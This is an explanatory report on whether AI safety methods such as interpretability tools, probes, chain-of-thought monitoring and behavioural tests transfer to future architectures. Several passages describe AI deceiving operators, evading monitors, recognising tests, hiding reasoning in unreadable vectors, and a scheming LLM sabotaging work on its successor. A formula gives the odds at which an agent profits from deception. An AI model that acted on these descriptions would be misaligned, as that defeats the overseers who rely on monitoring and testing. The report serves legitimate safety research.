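# Designing AI safety research that stays valid for unforeseen architectures

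## What does a piece of safety research assume about the system it is for?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Researchers experiment on current systems, but the systems that worry many of them most do not exist yet and may be designed differently. Whether a current result will hold for those future systems depends on what the research assumes about the system.

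An AI system's architecture is the arrangement of its parts and the routes information takes through them. Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An input, represented as a list of numbers, passes through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers each layer produces are called activations. Most large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use an architecture called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its distinctive part is attention, a mechanism that lets the network draw directly on earlier words as it processes each word. An older design, the recurrent network, reads one word at a time and carries forward a running summary.

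A training procedure called gradient descent sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network examples, measures how bad the outputs are with a formula called a loss function, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Attention does not appear in the formula, and the same rule trains image classifiers and robot controllers.

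Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making a system pursue what its operators intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a system's weights and activations compute. They usually need white-box access, meaning they can inspect weights, activations or gradients. A black-box method uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so outside testers can use it even when the developer keeps the internals secret.

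### Levels of assumption

A method works only if certain things are true of the system it is applied to. These conditions can be as specific as a particular arrangement of layers or as general as the system having goals.

| What the method assumes | What the researcher works with | A system outside the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer | Attention layers and their activations | A recurrent network |
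| A language model that reasons in readable text | The written reasoning | A model that reasons in internal vectors |
| A network trained by gradient descent | Activations, gradients, the course of training | A network found by evolutionary search |
| Any learned system | Training data and the signal that rewarded success | A hand-written set of rules |
| Any program with inputs and outputs | Recorded behaviour | A system whose actions nobody can observe |
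| Any agent that pursues goals | A description of its goals and options | A pocket calculator |

The ordering from narrow to wide is rough because the categories only partly overlap. A recurrent network can write out readable reasoning, while a transformer that labels photographs writes none. A theory of goal-seeking agents covers animals and companies as well as software, but excludes many programs.

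### Would this system deceive its operators?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a system would give its operators a false belief because that belief served its objective. If the system is a transformer, the researcher can trace which earlier words the attention layers drew on when the model gave a misleading answer, then switch off single components and see whether the answer changes. *AI 'thinking' words it never says* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found a small set of internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, each linked to one word, which can be active while the model writes something else. A researcher could check whether patterns for words about concealment are active when the model gives a reassuring answer. The finding is about Claude models, but the technique is named after the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, and derivatives exist for many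 networks without attention layers. The technique may therefore apply to other architectures, though only measurement can show whether they develop the same patterns.

A researcher who stops assuming a transformer but still assumes readable reasoning can study the text a model writes as it reasons. A network can do only so much computation in one pass, an amount researchers call its depth. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that models get round this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back in. These notes are the model's chain of thought, and chain-of-thought monitoring means reading them for bad intentions or errors. A monitor can detect deception without any knowledge of the weights if the plan to mislead appears in the notes. OpenAI reported in 2025 that such monitoring had helped it catch misbehaviour while training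 a model. However, the notes are an incomplete record, and models can differ in how well they keep a plan out of them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, says the company found GPT-6.2 Astra better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests.

Some experimental models write no reasoning. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) compares them with models that do. Ordinary written reasoning runs x → r → a, from a question x through a string of words r to an answer a. A continuous-thought model runs x → z₁ → … → z_L → a, where each z is a vector of numbers that the model feeds directly back into itself. These vectors have no inherent translation into words. If the model is still a network trained by gradient descent, a researcher can fit a probe to them, which is a small classifier of the form p = σ(w·h + b). In this formula, h is a vector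 of activations, w and b are fitted on examples labeled "deceptive" or "honest", and σ converts the result into a probability.

Some evidence suggests that probes recover information that the text leaves out. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites Chan and colleagues, who predicted misalignment more reliably from activations than from the written reasoning. It also cites Ramjee, who detected misaligned reasoning in the vectors of a continuous-thought model whose outputs looked fine. Ramjee's model had a deliberately planted backdoor, so the experimenter could know which runs were bad. Researchers would not have such labels for a system that became deceptive on its own. They can also deliberately train a small network to deceive and test whether further training removes the deception, which requires little beyond gradient descent.

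Without gradient descent, a researcher may no longer have a convenient set of activations to probe, but any learned system still has a relation between what the learning process rewarded and what it produced. If human graders score a convincing falsehood higher than an unwelcome truth, any process that selects for high scores will favour the falsehood, whether it uses gradients or breeds and culls candidates. Google DeepMind's general safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on roughly this reasoning. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with about human-level ability across most intellectual work.) The plan assumes that learning and search will be central to future systems, and infers that developers will need an accurate signal of whether an action is good or bad, even when the system is more capable than its overseers. It also acknowledges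 that overseers can judge only actions that come up during training. Training would therefore not penalise a system that misled people only in circumstances that never arose during training.

A researcher who knows only that a program takes inputs and gives outputs can still set up situations and observe what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, lists tests for deceptive interactions with users, including one with a broken search tool. Anyone can give a system a faulty tool and check whether it reports the fault, even if the system contains no neural network. Operators can also restrict what the program can access. But these methods don't reveal why the program behaves as it does. An honest reply may come from an honest system or from one that has recognised a test, and Mowshowitz's commentary quotes OpenAI's finding that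 GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such recognition than its predecessor.

That weakness has more to do with the system's ability than its architecture. Taylor et al. (2016) argued that safety solutions must apply to systems much more capable than those of the time, and that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it relies on the system not knowing some fact it could discover. The fact that it is being tested is one such fact, so a behavioural test can carry over to every architecture and still stop working once the system is clever enough to recognise the test.

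The most general assumption is that the system has goals, with nothing assumed about the program that pursues them. Whether it deceives then depends on its incentives. Let U_h be the value to the agent of reporting honestly, U_s the value of a deception that succeeds, U_c the value of one that the operators discover, and q the chance of discovery. An agent that maximises expected value deceives when (1 − q)U_s + qU_c > U_h. With U_h = 20, U_s = 100 and U_c = 0, deception has the higher expected value whenever the chance of discovery is below 80 per cent. The inequality applies equally to a transformer, a machine of unknown design and a building contractor, but it can't predict what any of them will do until somebody supplies the numbers. It also assumes that the system weighs outcomes in this way, which is hard to establish without studying its behaviour or internals.

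### What is changing in 2026

The assumption most immediately threatened is that a model's reasoning is readable. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates is probably around 100 in the most advanced models. The model can reason for more steps by writing notes and feeding the text back into the first layer. It could instead feed back the vector from the last layer, which people can't read. Researchers call this form of reasoning "neuralese".

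In September 2026 *The Information* reported, from one anonymous source, that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique in which a model loops through layers again to do more computation before it has to write anything. Hashim's account quotes the response of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Pachocki did not deny the looping. If his figure is right, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Mint's opinion piece *AI models that don't explain themselves* points out that OpenAI did acknowledge its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model.

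Research prototypes depart further from written reasoning than current models do, but only on a small scale. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, calls the move from written to internal reasoning a "fundamental paradigm change". Existing methods typically reason with only around ten internal vectors, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). A current model can write pages of notes, which is far more.

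Reasoning can also become less readable without a change of architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well a model reasons without writing anything and how far it can control the content of its written reasoning, as proxies for how easy it is to monitor. Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, as did lower perplexity, which means better text prediction. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, could increase control over written reasoning, as could training on text generated by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but still expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

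Three other changes strain different assumptions:

- Diffusion language models start from masked or scrambled text and revise many positions at once over several rounds, where an ordinary LLM writes from left to right. Their drafts may be readable, but a monitor can no longer count on finding the reasoning before the answer.
- Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which compress everything read so far into a summary of fixed size. A researcher who traces a misleading answer through attention loses the trail wherever the information passes through that summary.
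- Learning after deployment would mean that a system's weights keep changing while people use it. Present LLMs mostly keep theirs fixed between releases. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes as believing that developers cannot turn current training methods into real continual learning, though others may well try.

Learning after deployment is a particular problem for black-box testing. The validity of a behavioural test doesn't depend on whether a model uses attention, state-space layers or internal vectors, but it does require that the system people use in June is the same one the testers examined in May.

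### How different will later systems be?

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects modest changes between current systems and broadly superhuman AI. In 2016, before the transformer existed, he described "prosaic" AI: systems that could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He imagined a large neural network combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and trained with a variant of reinforcement learning. In 2026 he judged this a good description of current systems, and he suspects that the remaining changes will be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. He also argued in 2016 that work on prosaic AI would keep much of its value even if his forecast failed, because the systems people built instead would probably use many of the same techniques.

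Google DeepMind's plan makes a similar assumption, partly for economic reasons. The current approach has a strong record and a head start in expertise and capital. As long as it keeps producing results, investors have less reason to fund an alternative, and DeepMind sees no mature alternative that is as promising. The plan states that after a paradigm shift, many of its proposals "will no longer be appropriate".

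Yann LeCun thinks that shift is necessary. LeCun won the Turing Award for helping develop modern neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint that LLMs manipulate language well but are helpless in the physical world. He wants systems with a world model, a component that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action, so that the system can plan by comparing predicted results. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he told an audience in Paris in September that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence and presented his own design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, as a better one.

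How much safety research would no longer apply to such a system depends on where its design branches off from that of LLMs. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats AI designs as a family tree and discusses how recent an ancestor future AGI will share with LLMs. LeCun's designs branch off at the transformer and may stay within deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. There might then be no chain of thought to monitor, but probes and studies of gradient descent could still apply. The critic Gary Marcus expects a mixture of deep learning and something else, in which case those tools wouldn't work on part of the system either.

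Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. His evidence that one exists is the human cortex. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify, that invented farming and rockets without a redesign. He objects to calling brain-like AGI "just" another kind of machine learning, because transformers and an older kind of recurrent network already differ in how much performance they get from a given amount of computation, and he expects the next gap to be far wider. He also expects the new systems to be more prone to scheming and deception than LLMs. The essay assumes without argument that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, and Byrnes allows that he could be wrong about this. In a 2026 conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes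 on his mainline takeoff*, he still expected the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different.

Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of system does anything impressive, it will take between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. If he is right, safety researchers who waited to see the architecture before adapting their methods would have very little time to do so.

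## Do findings about one architecture hold in another?

The easiest approach to unknown architectures is to ignore them, study current systems, and hope the results carry over. Researchers can check whether findings carry over when a new architecture appears. In 2024, several groups tried tools built for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent language models that predict text about as well as transformers of the same size.

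A Mamba layer carries a state h from word to word. If x_t is the input at word t, the update is h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t. A_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and B_t sets how much of the new word it adds. The network computes both from the current word. The layer also has a short convolution, which blends each word with the few just before it. It has no attention heads, which transformers use to draw information from earlier words.

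### Transformer tools on recurrent networks

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* For two of the tools, they compared a Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, so the models differed mainly in architecture.

One tool was the tuned lens, which extracts a prediction of the next word from a network's intermediate layers. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l), and a final step turns the total into word probabilities. The lens applies that final step early, after a small learned correction. This requires a running total, which Mamba and RWKV also have, but not attention. In both, as in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

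Steering worked less well, though it was weak in the transformer too. The researchers averaged a model's activations over answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average over answers that didn't, and added the difference back in while the model was answering. They tried this on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a survival instinct. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for BTLM, and sycophancy and refusal hardly changed. They could also steer Mamba through its state h, which a transformer doesn't have, but this added little to the effect.

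In the experiment closest to the problem of deception, Paulo and colleagues trained "quirky" Mamba and BTLM models to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then applied them to hard questions with Bob. The scores below are for a simple probe based on the difference between average activations for true and false answers. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

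| Task | Mamba | BTLM (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Science questions | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Multiplication | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Addition | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Squaring | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Average of all eleven tasks | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On average, the probe recovered the truth about as well from Mamba as from the transformer. It also failed on the same task, squaring, where it barely beat guessing in either model, although both models could separate right from wrong answers fairly well when the prompt said Alice (0.77 and 0.76). A researcher who knew about this weakness in transformers would have been right to expect it in Mamba.

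### Features and circuits

None of these tools shows how a network arrives at an answer. For that, researchers look for circuits, small sets of components that together carry out a task. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested Mamba on a task that other researchers had already studied in transformers. Given that Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office and that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to somebody, the model has to supply "Lucas". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran the model on an altered sentence, stored its activations, pasted some of them into a run on the original sentence and checked whether the answer changed.

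This method needed some adaptation for Mamba. In a transformer, information moves between words only through attention, so a researcher knows where to cut. In Mamba, it moves through both the convolution and the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cut both routes in every layer, then restored layers one at a time until the model was right about 90 per cent of the time. Every minimal set of restored layers they found included layer 39 of 48. They could also make the model output a different name by overwriting what that layer had stored. They call this initial evidence that circuit tools work on Mamba, which seems fair given that they tested one task on one model with 370 million parameters.

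Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, asked whether the two architectures learn the same concepts. They used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations x as a much longer list f of mostly zeros. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction of x from f. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, stands for something a person can recognise. The autoencoder receives only a list of numbers, so it works the same way whatever kind of layer produced them.

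Wang and colleagues ran a million tokens (words or pieces of words) through Mamba and through Pythia, a transformer trained on the same data. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. The average correlation was 0.74. As a baseline, they matched Pythia against a second Pythia trained from a different random start and got 0.76. Even two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average correlation by only about 0.02 more than changing the random start did. When they compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between Mamba and Pythia.

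Simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or a punctuation mark, matched best. Features with more complex meanings mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythias, so architecture may not be the cause. But the concepts that matter for safety, such as concealment, are probably complex. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a stronger claim of "near-complete alignment" between a Mamba and a Pythia. However, it searched a Pythia dictionary of 32,768 features for counterparts to features from a Mamba dictionary of 12,288, and it acknowledges that the larger search space may inflate the result.

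Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits that a transformer and Mamba use to complete repeated patterns. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, the model predicts "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". In a transformer, one attention head marks each word with the word before it, and a second head uses the mark to find what followed last time. In Mamba, which has no attention heads, a convolution combines the two words and writes them into the state, which the model uses when it processes later words. Mamba also writes the information one position later than seems necessary. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso saw a similar shift in their larger Mamba, and neither group could explain it. Someone who knew the transformer circuit would know which algorithm to look for in Mamba, but would have to find the components from scratch.

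### Diffusion models and hybrids

Mamba still reads and writes from left to right, so it differs from a transformer less than some newer designs do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, the field's classic work deals almost entirely with transformers, and many techniques and insights do not directly apply to diffusion models, which revise a whole text over several rounds. Diffusion models may still contain a transformer, but they use it differently.

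Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, got sparse autoencoders to work on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, after changing the procedure. While a diffusion model is generating text, some positions are filled in and others are still blank, so they had to choose which positions to collect activations from, and they trained separate autoencoders for each kind. They also had to repeat any steering in every round of generation, and their tests used 30 rounds.

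The resulting features were interpretable, but some measurements differed from those in ordinary LLMs. Replacing a layer's activations in an ordinary LLM with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model predict text a little worse, and researchers use the size of this loss to check the autoencoder. In early layers of the diffusion models, the replacement sometimes improved predictions. Steering was often stronger than in comparable LLMs, particularly in late layers, perhaps because there were 30 chances to intervene. The method therefore worked on the diffusion models, but researchers would need new baselines to interpret its results.

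Hybrid models mix attention with state-space layers like Mamba's. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports experiments that disabled parts of several hybrids and found that only the attention layers retrieved information from earlier in the text. In pure Mamba, state-space layers do this themselves, storing and returning the word pairs in the circuit above. If both results are right, a finding about one type of layer can fail in another network that contains the same type, because that network also has layers better suited to the task. This matters for the near future because developers can introduce new layers a few at a time, and there may be no clear point at which a model stops being a transformer.

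### Reasoning that nobody can read

Of these tools, chain-of-thought monitoring depends most clearly on a model's design. It works only as long as models need to write notes to solve long problems, and a model that passes internal vectors back to itself doesn't need to. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues from several AI laboratories urged developers to preserve readable reasoning and to consider how training and design decisions affect monitorability. They also called for more research on what keeps reasoning monitorable. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it could monitor GPT-6 Astra less well than the previous model, which suggests that such considerations have not been decisive so far.

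Losing the text might matter less if researchers could translate the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested this on two designs, Coconut and CODI, which each take six internal steps before answering. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers removed these steps. Earlier work had claimed that the steps performed a sophisticated parallel search. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer with or without the steps, the advantage of using them almost vanished, so it had probably come from the training.

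Arithmetic problems did require some of the steps. In one, a woman spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus, and the model has to work out the total time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten vocabulary entries closest to each of the model's internal vectors. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 each topped the list at some step, in that order, with other entries on top in between. A person would work them out in the same order. An automatic search found a complete expected solution in this way for 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model.

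This is encouraging, but the way these models were trained made them likely to be readable. Coconut first reasons in words, and training gradually replaces the written steps with vectors. CODI is trained alongside a version of itself that reasons in text. A system that learned internal reasoning only from whether its final answers were right would have no written solution to imitate, and its vectors might not resemble anything in the vocabulary. The models studied were also small, with at most about a billion parameters.

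Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built a method that doesn't require the solution in advance. It starts with a guess about what a vector encodes, then changes the question and checks whether the vector changes as the guess implies. This produced a verified explanation for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. Safety monitoring requires understanding the cases where something has gone wrong, which is where the method was weakest. A failure to find an explanation could still serve as a warning.

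### Do models of the same world converge?

Experiments on Mamba or Coconut cannot cover an architecture that nobody has invented. To expect their findings to hold there, a researcher needs a reason why different systems would end up alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers one. A photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" both reflect the same object. On this view, networks that learn from enough such data should converge on the same statistical model of the world that produced it, whatever their architecture.

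Huh and colleagues give three reasons why convergence would increase with scale. First, fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions. Second, larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to express the best one, whereas two small networks would each learn a different approximation. Third, larger networks have a stronger bias toward simple solutions, which further reduces the range of solutions they learn.

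Huh and colleagues tested the idea by comparing which items different networks treat as similar. For each picture or caption, they listed its nearest neighbours in each of two networks and measured how much the lists overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with each other. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, even though the language models had learned from text alone. The researchers concede that systems with different senses may never converge fully, since touch can convey the shape of a ball but not its colour.

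*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one text encoder's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to documents, into another's without seeing any document encoded by both. For two pairs of encoders, the translated vector was closest to the right document's vector 99 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with zero without translation. The encoders were transformers, so this is weak evidence about other architectures. If the method worked for the internal activations of any system, researchers could translate an unfamiliar AI's concepts into those of a language model they already understood.

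Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the reported convergence is an artefact of measurement. Many similarity scores rise with the width of a network, the number of values in each of its vectors. Suppose a researcher uses n items to compare two networks that have widths d₁ and d₂ and nothing in common. The squared size of their cross-covariance, a standard measure of overlap, should be zero, but its expected value for standardised data is d₁d₂/(n − 1). Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, which raises the best score by chance.

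Gröger and colleagues correct the similarity scores by shuffling the items, so that one network's vector for a dog may be paired with the other's vector for a bridge, and counting only the excess over the shuffled scores. After this correction, overall similarity no longer grew much with scale, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. The chance level for that agreement is k/(n − 1) for lists of k neighbours among n items, or about 1 per cent for 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, regardless of width. They conclude that networks come to agree about which things are close to each other but not about how far apart they are.

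Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove the trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

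Even if two systems represent the world in the same way, they may use those representations differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66 per cent of the time when applied to another model, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time.

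Usama and Chang's similarity scores call for some caution. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, higher than the 0.612 for trained networks in the same check. The high score for early layers may therefore reflect the transformer architecture that all the models used more than any shared knowledge. The correctness probe result doesn't rely on that measure, and it suggests that a probe for what a model is about to do may transfer worse than a probe for what the model has read. That would be a problem for detecting deception, which depends on what a system does with its knowledge. There is also less reason to expect systems to converge in how they use knowledge, because the world constrains how a system represents a bridge but doesn't determine whether the system will lie about one.

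### If the first dangerous AI is not a language model

Safety research can also be useful when its findings don't transfer. An argument from early 2026 concerns what LLM alignment research would have contributed by the time the first AI capable of taking over exists, if that AI is quite unlike today's LLMs.

Researchers could partly answer this by running the same studies on the new system. Behavioural evaluations, and much of the software that generates test scenarios and sorts through the results, need only a system's inputs and outputs. Many experiments need little more than the ability to train the system. For example, safety researchers deliberately train flaws into LLMs to study how the flaws spread, such as by rewarding a model for bad behaviour on one narrow task and checking whether it starts misbehaving elsewhere. The results may not hold for another system, but the question and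 the experimental design remain useful. AI coding assistants could help researchers repeat the studies quickly, which would matter if Byrnes is right that it would take very little research to get from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence.

LLM alignment research could also matter for a new architecture if LLMs do much of the work of building it, because their alignment would affect the result. A scheming LLM could sabotage safety work on its successor or give the successor its own goals. An LLM with no such plans could still do harm by claiming to have solved a problem when nobody can easily check the result. Trustworthy LLMs could monitor the new system and help researchers study it. This benefit doesn't depend on the two architectures being similar, but LLMs would have to be capable enough to contribute before the new system arrives. Better-behaved LLMs might also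 help people build the dangerous system sooner. None of this shows that LLM research is the best use of a researcher's time, which would require comparing it with the alternatives.

The most serious objection is that the new system may generalise differently. For example, a questionnaire that detects sycophancy in LLMs is useful because LLMs that agree too readily with its imaginary users also flatter real ones. Researchers know this from experience with LLMs, and the connection may be a product of how LLMs learn. Another kind of system could get an excellent score and still flatter its users. The test would run normally, so nothing would alert the researchers that it had stopped measuring sycophancy.

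Experiments with deliberately flawed models face the same risk. Researchers already worry that a flaw they train into an LLM might differ from one that would arise by itself, and in an unfamiliar system they would find it even harder to judge how similar the two are. Convergence would help if it extended to how systems generalise, but the studies above measured only how networks represent pictures and text. Before relying on an old test, researchers would have to check that the new system's scores still predicted how it behaved in ordinary use.

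## How have explanation methods built for any model performed?

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are two popular explanation methods meant to work on any model, including models their designers hadn't seen. Both were published before transformer language models existed.

Both are black-box methods that perform feature attribution, which means they score how much each part of an input, such as a word in an email or a loan applicant's income, contributed to the model's output. These parts are called features, but they are different from the internal features that sparse autoencoders find.

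### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME treats the model as a black box, partly for the "flexibility to explain future classifiers", which are models that sort inputs into categories. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a particular input, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres.

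Suppose a classifier has decided that an email is about atheism. To explain the decision, LIME:

1. makes several thousand copies of the email and deletes a random selection of words from each;
2. runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability it gives to "atheism";
3. gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original;
4. fits a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than about ten words. The coefficient of each word is its score.

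In symbols, the explanation is ξ(x) = argmin_g [L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)]. Here f is the classifier, g is the simple model, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short. L measures how badly g imitates f near the email x:

L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which of the original words remain in z. D is the distance between z and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The formula uses only the outputs of f, so f could be a neural network, a set of decision trees or a type of model not yet invented.

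In an early test by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier correctly labelled 94 per cent of the emails held back from training. LIME showed that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training emails, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism category. On web pages about religion, the classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time. Ordinary people hired online who saw the explanations could usually tell that a cleaned-up version would do better, although it had scored lower on the held-back emails.

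In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted it after seeing its predictions, but only three did after LIME highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

Ribeiro and colleagues described two cases where LIME would fail. If a model classifies a photograph as "retro" because of its sepia tint, no patch of the image is responsible, so scoring patches can't explain the decision. If the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the input, no linear model will approximate it well.

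### SHAP

LIME's weights were a reasonable guess, but there was no proof that they were the right ones. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced them with weights derived from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In their method, SHAP, the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. Let v(S) be the average output when only the features in the set S are known, and let F be the set of all features. The score of feature i is

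φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The last bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to the features already in S. The factorials weight this change so that the sum is its average over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a model outputs 0.1 when it is given neither of two features, 0.4 when given only the first, 0.2 when given only the second, and 0.9 when given both. The first feature adds 0.3 if it is added before the second and 0.7 if it is added after, so its score is the average, 0.5. The second feature adds 0.1 or 0.5, so its score is 0.3. The two scores sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

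Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP is the only method that explains an output as a sum of scores and meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This guarantee helps explain SHAP's appeal. Calculating the scores exactly requires an output for each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of n features. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which samples some of the subsets and fits a linear model to their outputs, as LIME does.

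### Inputs the model never meets

Most models can't run with part of the input missing, so SHAP has to substitute values for the missing part. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both usual ways of doing this cause problems.

Kernel SHAP takes the missing values from other examples. If a model's inputs are a room's length, width and area, Kernel SHAP may keep a length of 3 metres and a width of 4 metres but take the area from a different room, so the model receives a 3-by-4-metre room with an area of 50 square metres. The training data contained no such room, so the model's output is more or less arbitrary, but it still affects the explanation.

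The alternative is to fill the gap only with values that fit the known ones. This requires a separate model of how the features are related. It can also give credit to a feature that the model being explained doesn't use, because that feature is correlated with one it does use. Adding an exact copy of a feature also changes the scores. If the example above had a third feature that always equaled the second, the first feature's score would rise from 0.5 to about 0.57 and the other two would get about 0.12 each, even though the predictions on real data would stay the same.

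Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP generates. They built models that discriminated illegally against real applicants but behaved differently on these inputs, so the explanations made the models look fair. An AI system that recognises when it is being tested poses a similar problem, but these models didn't need to be intelligent because their designers had built the recognition in.

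### What the scores fail to reveal

Attributions can mislead even when the inputs are realistic and the arithmetic is exact. Kumar and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, while the average output is 0, so x's attribution is +2. That person might reasonably conclude that increasing x would raise the output further, but any change in x would lower it.

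In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argue that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that is enough to determine the prediction. Suppose a rule approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor or has no debts. For an applicant with both a guarantor and debts, the guarantor is enough for approval, so the debts are irrelevant. But if all four combinations are equally common, the debts still get a Shapley value of −0.125, while the guarantor gets 0.375.

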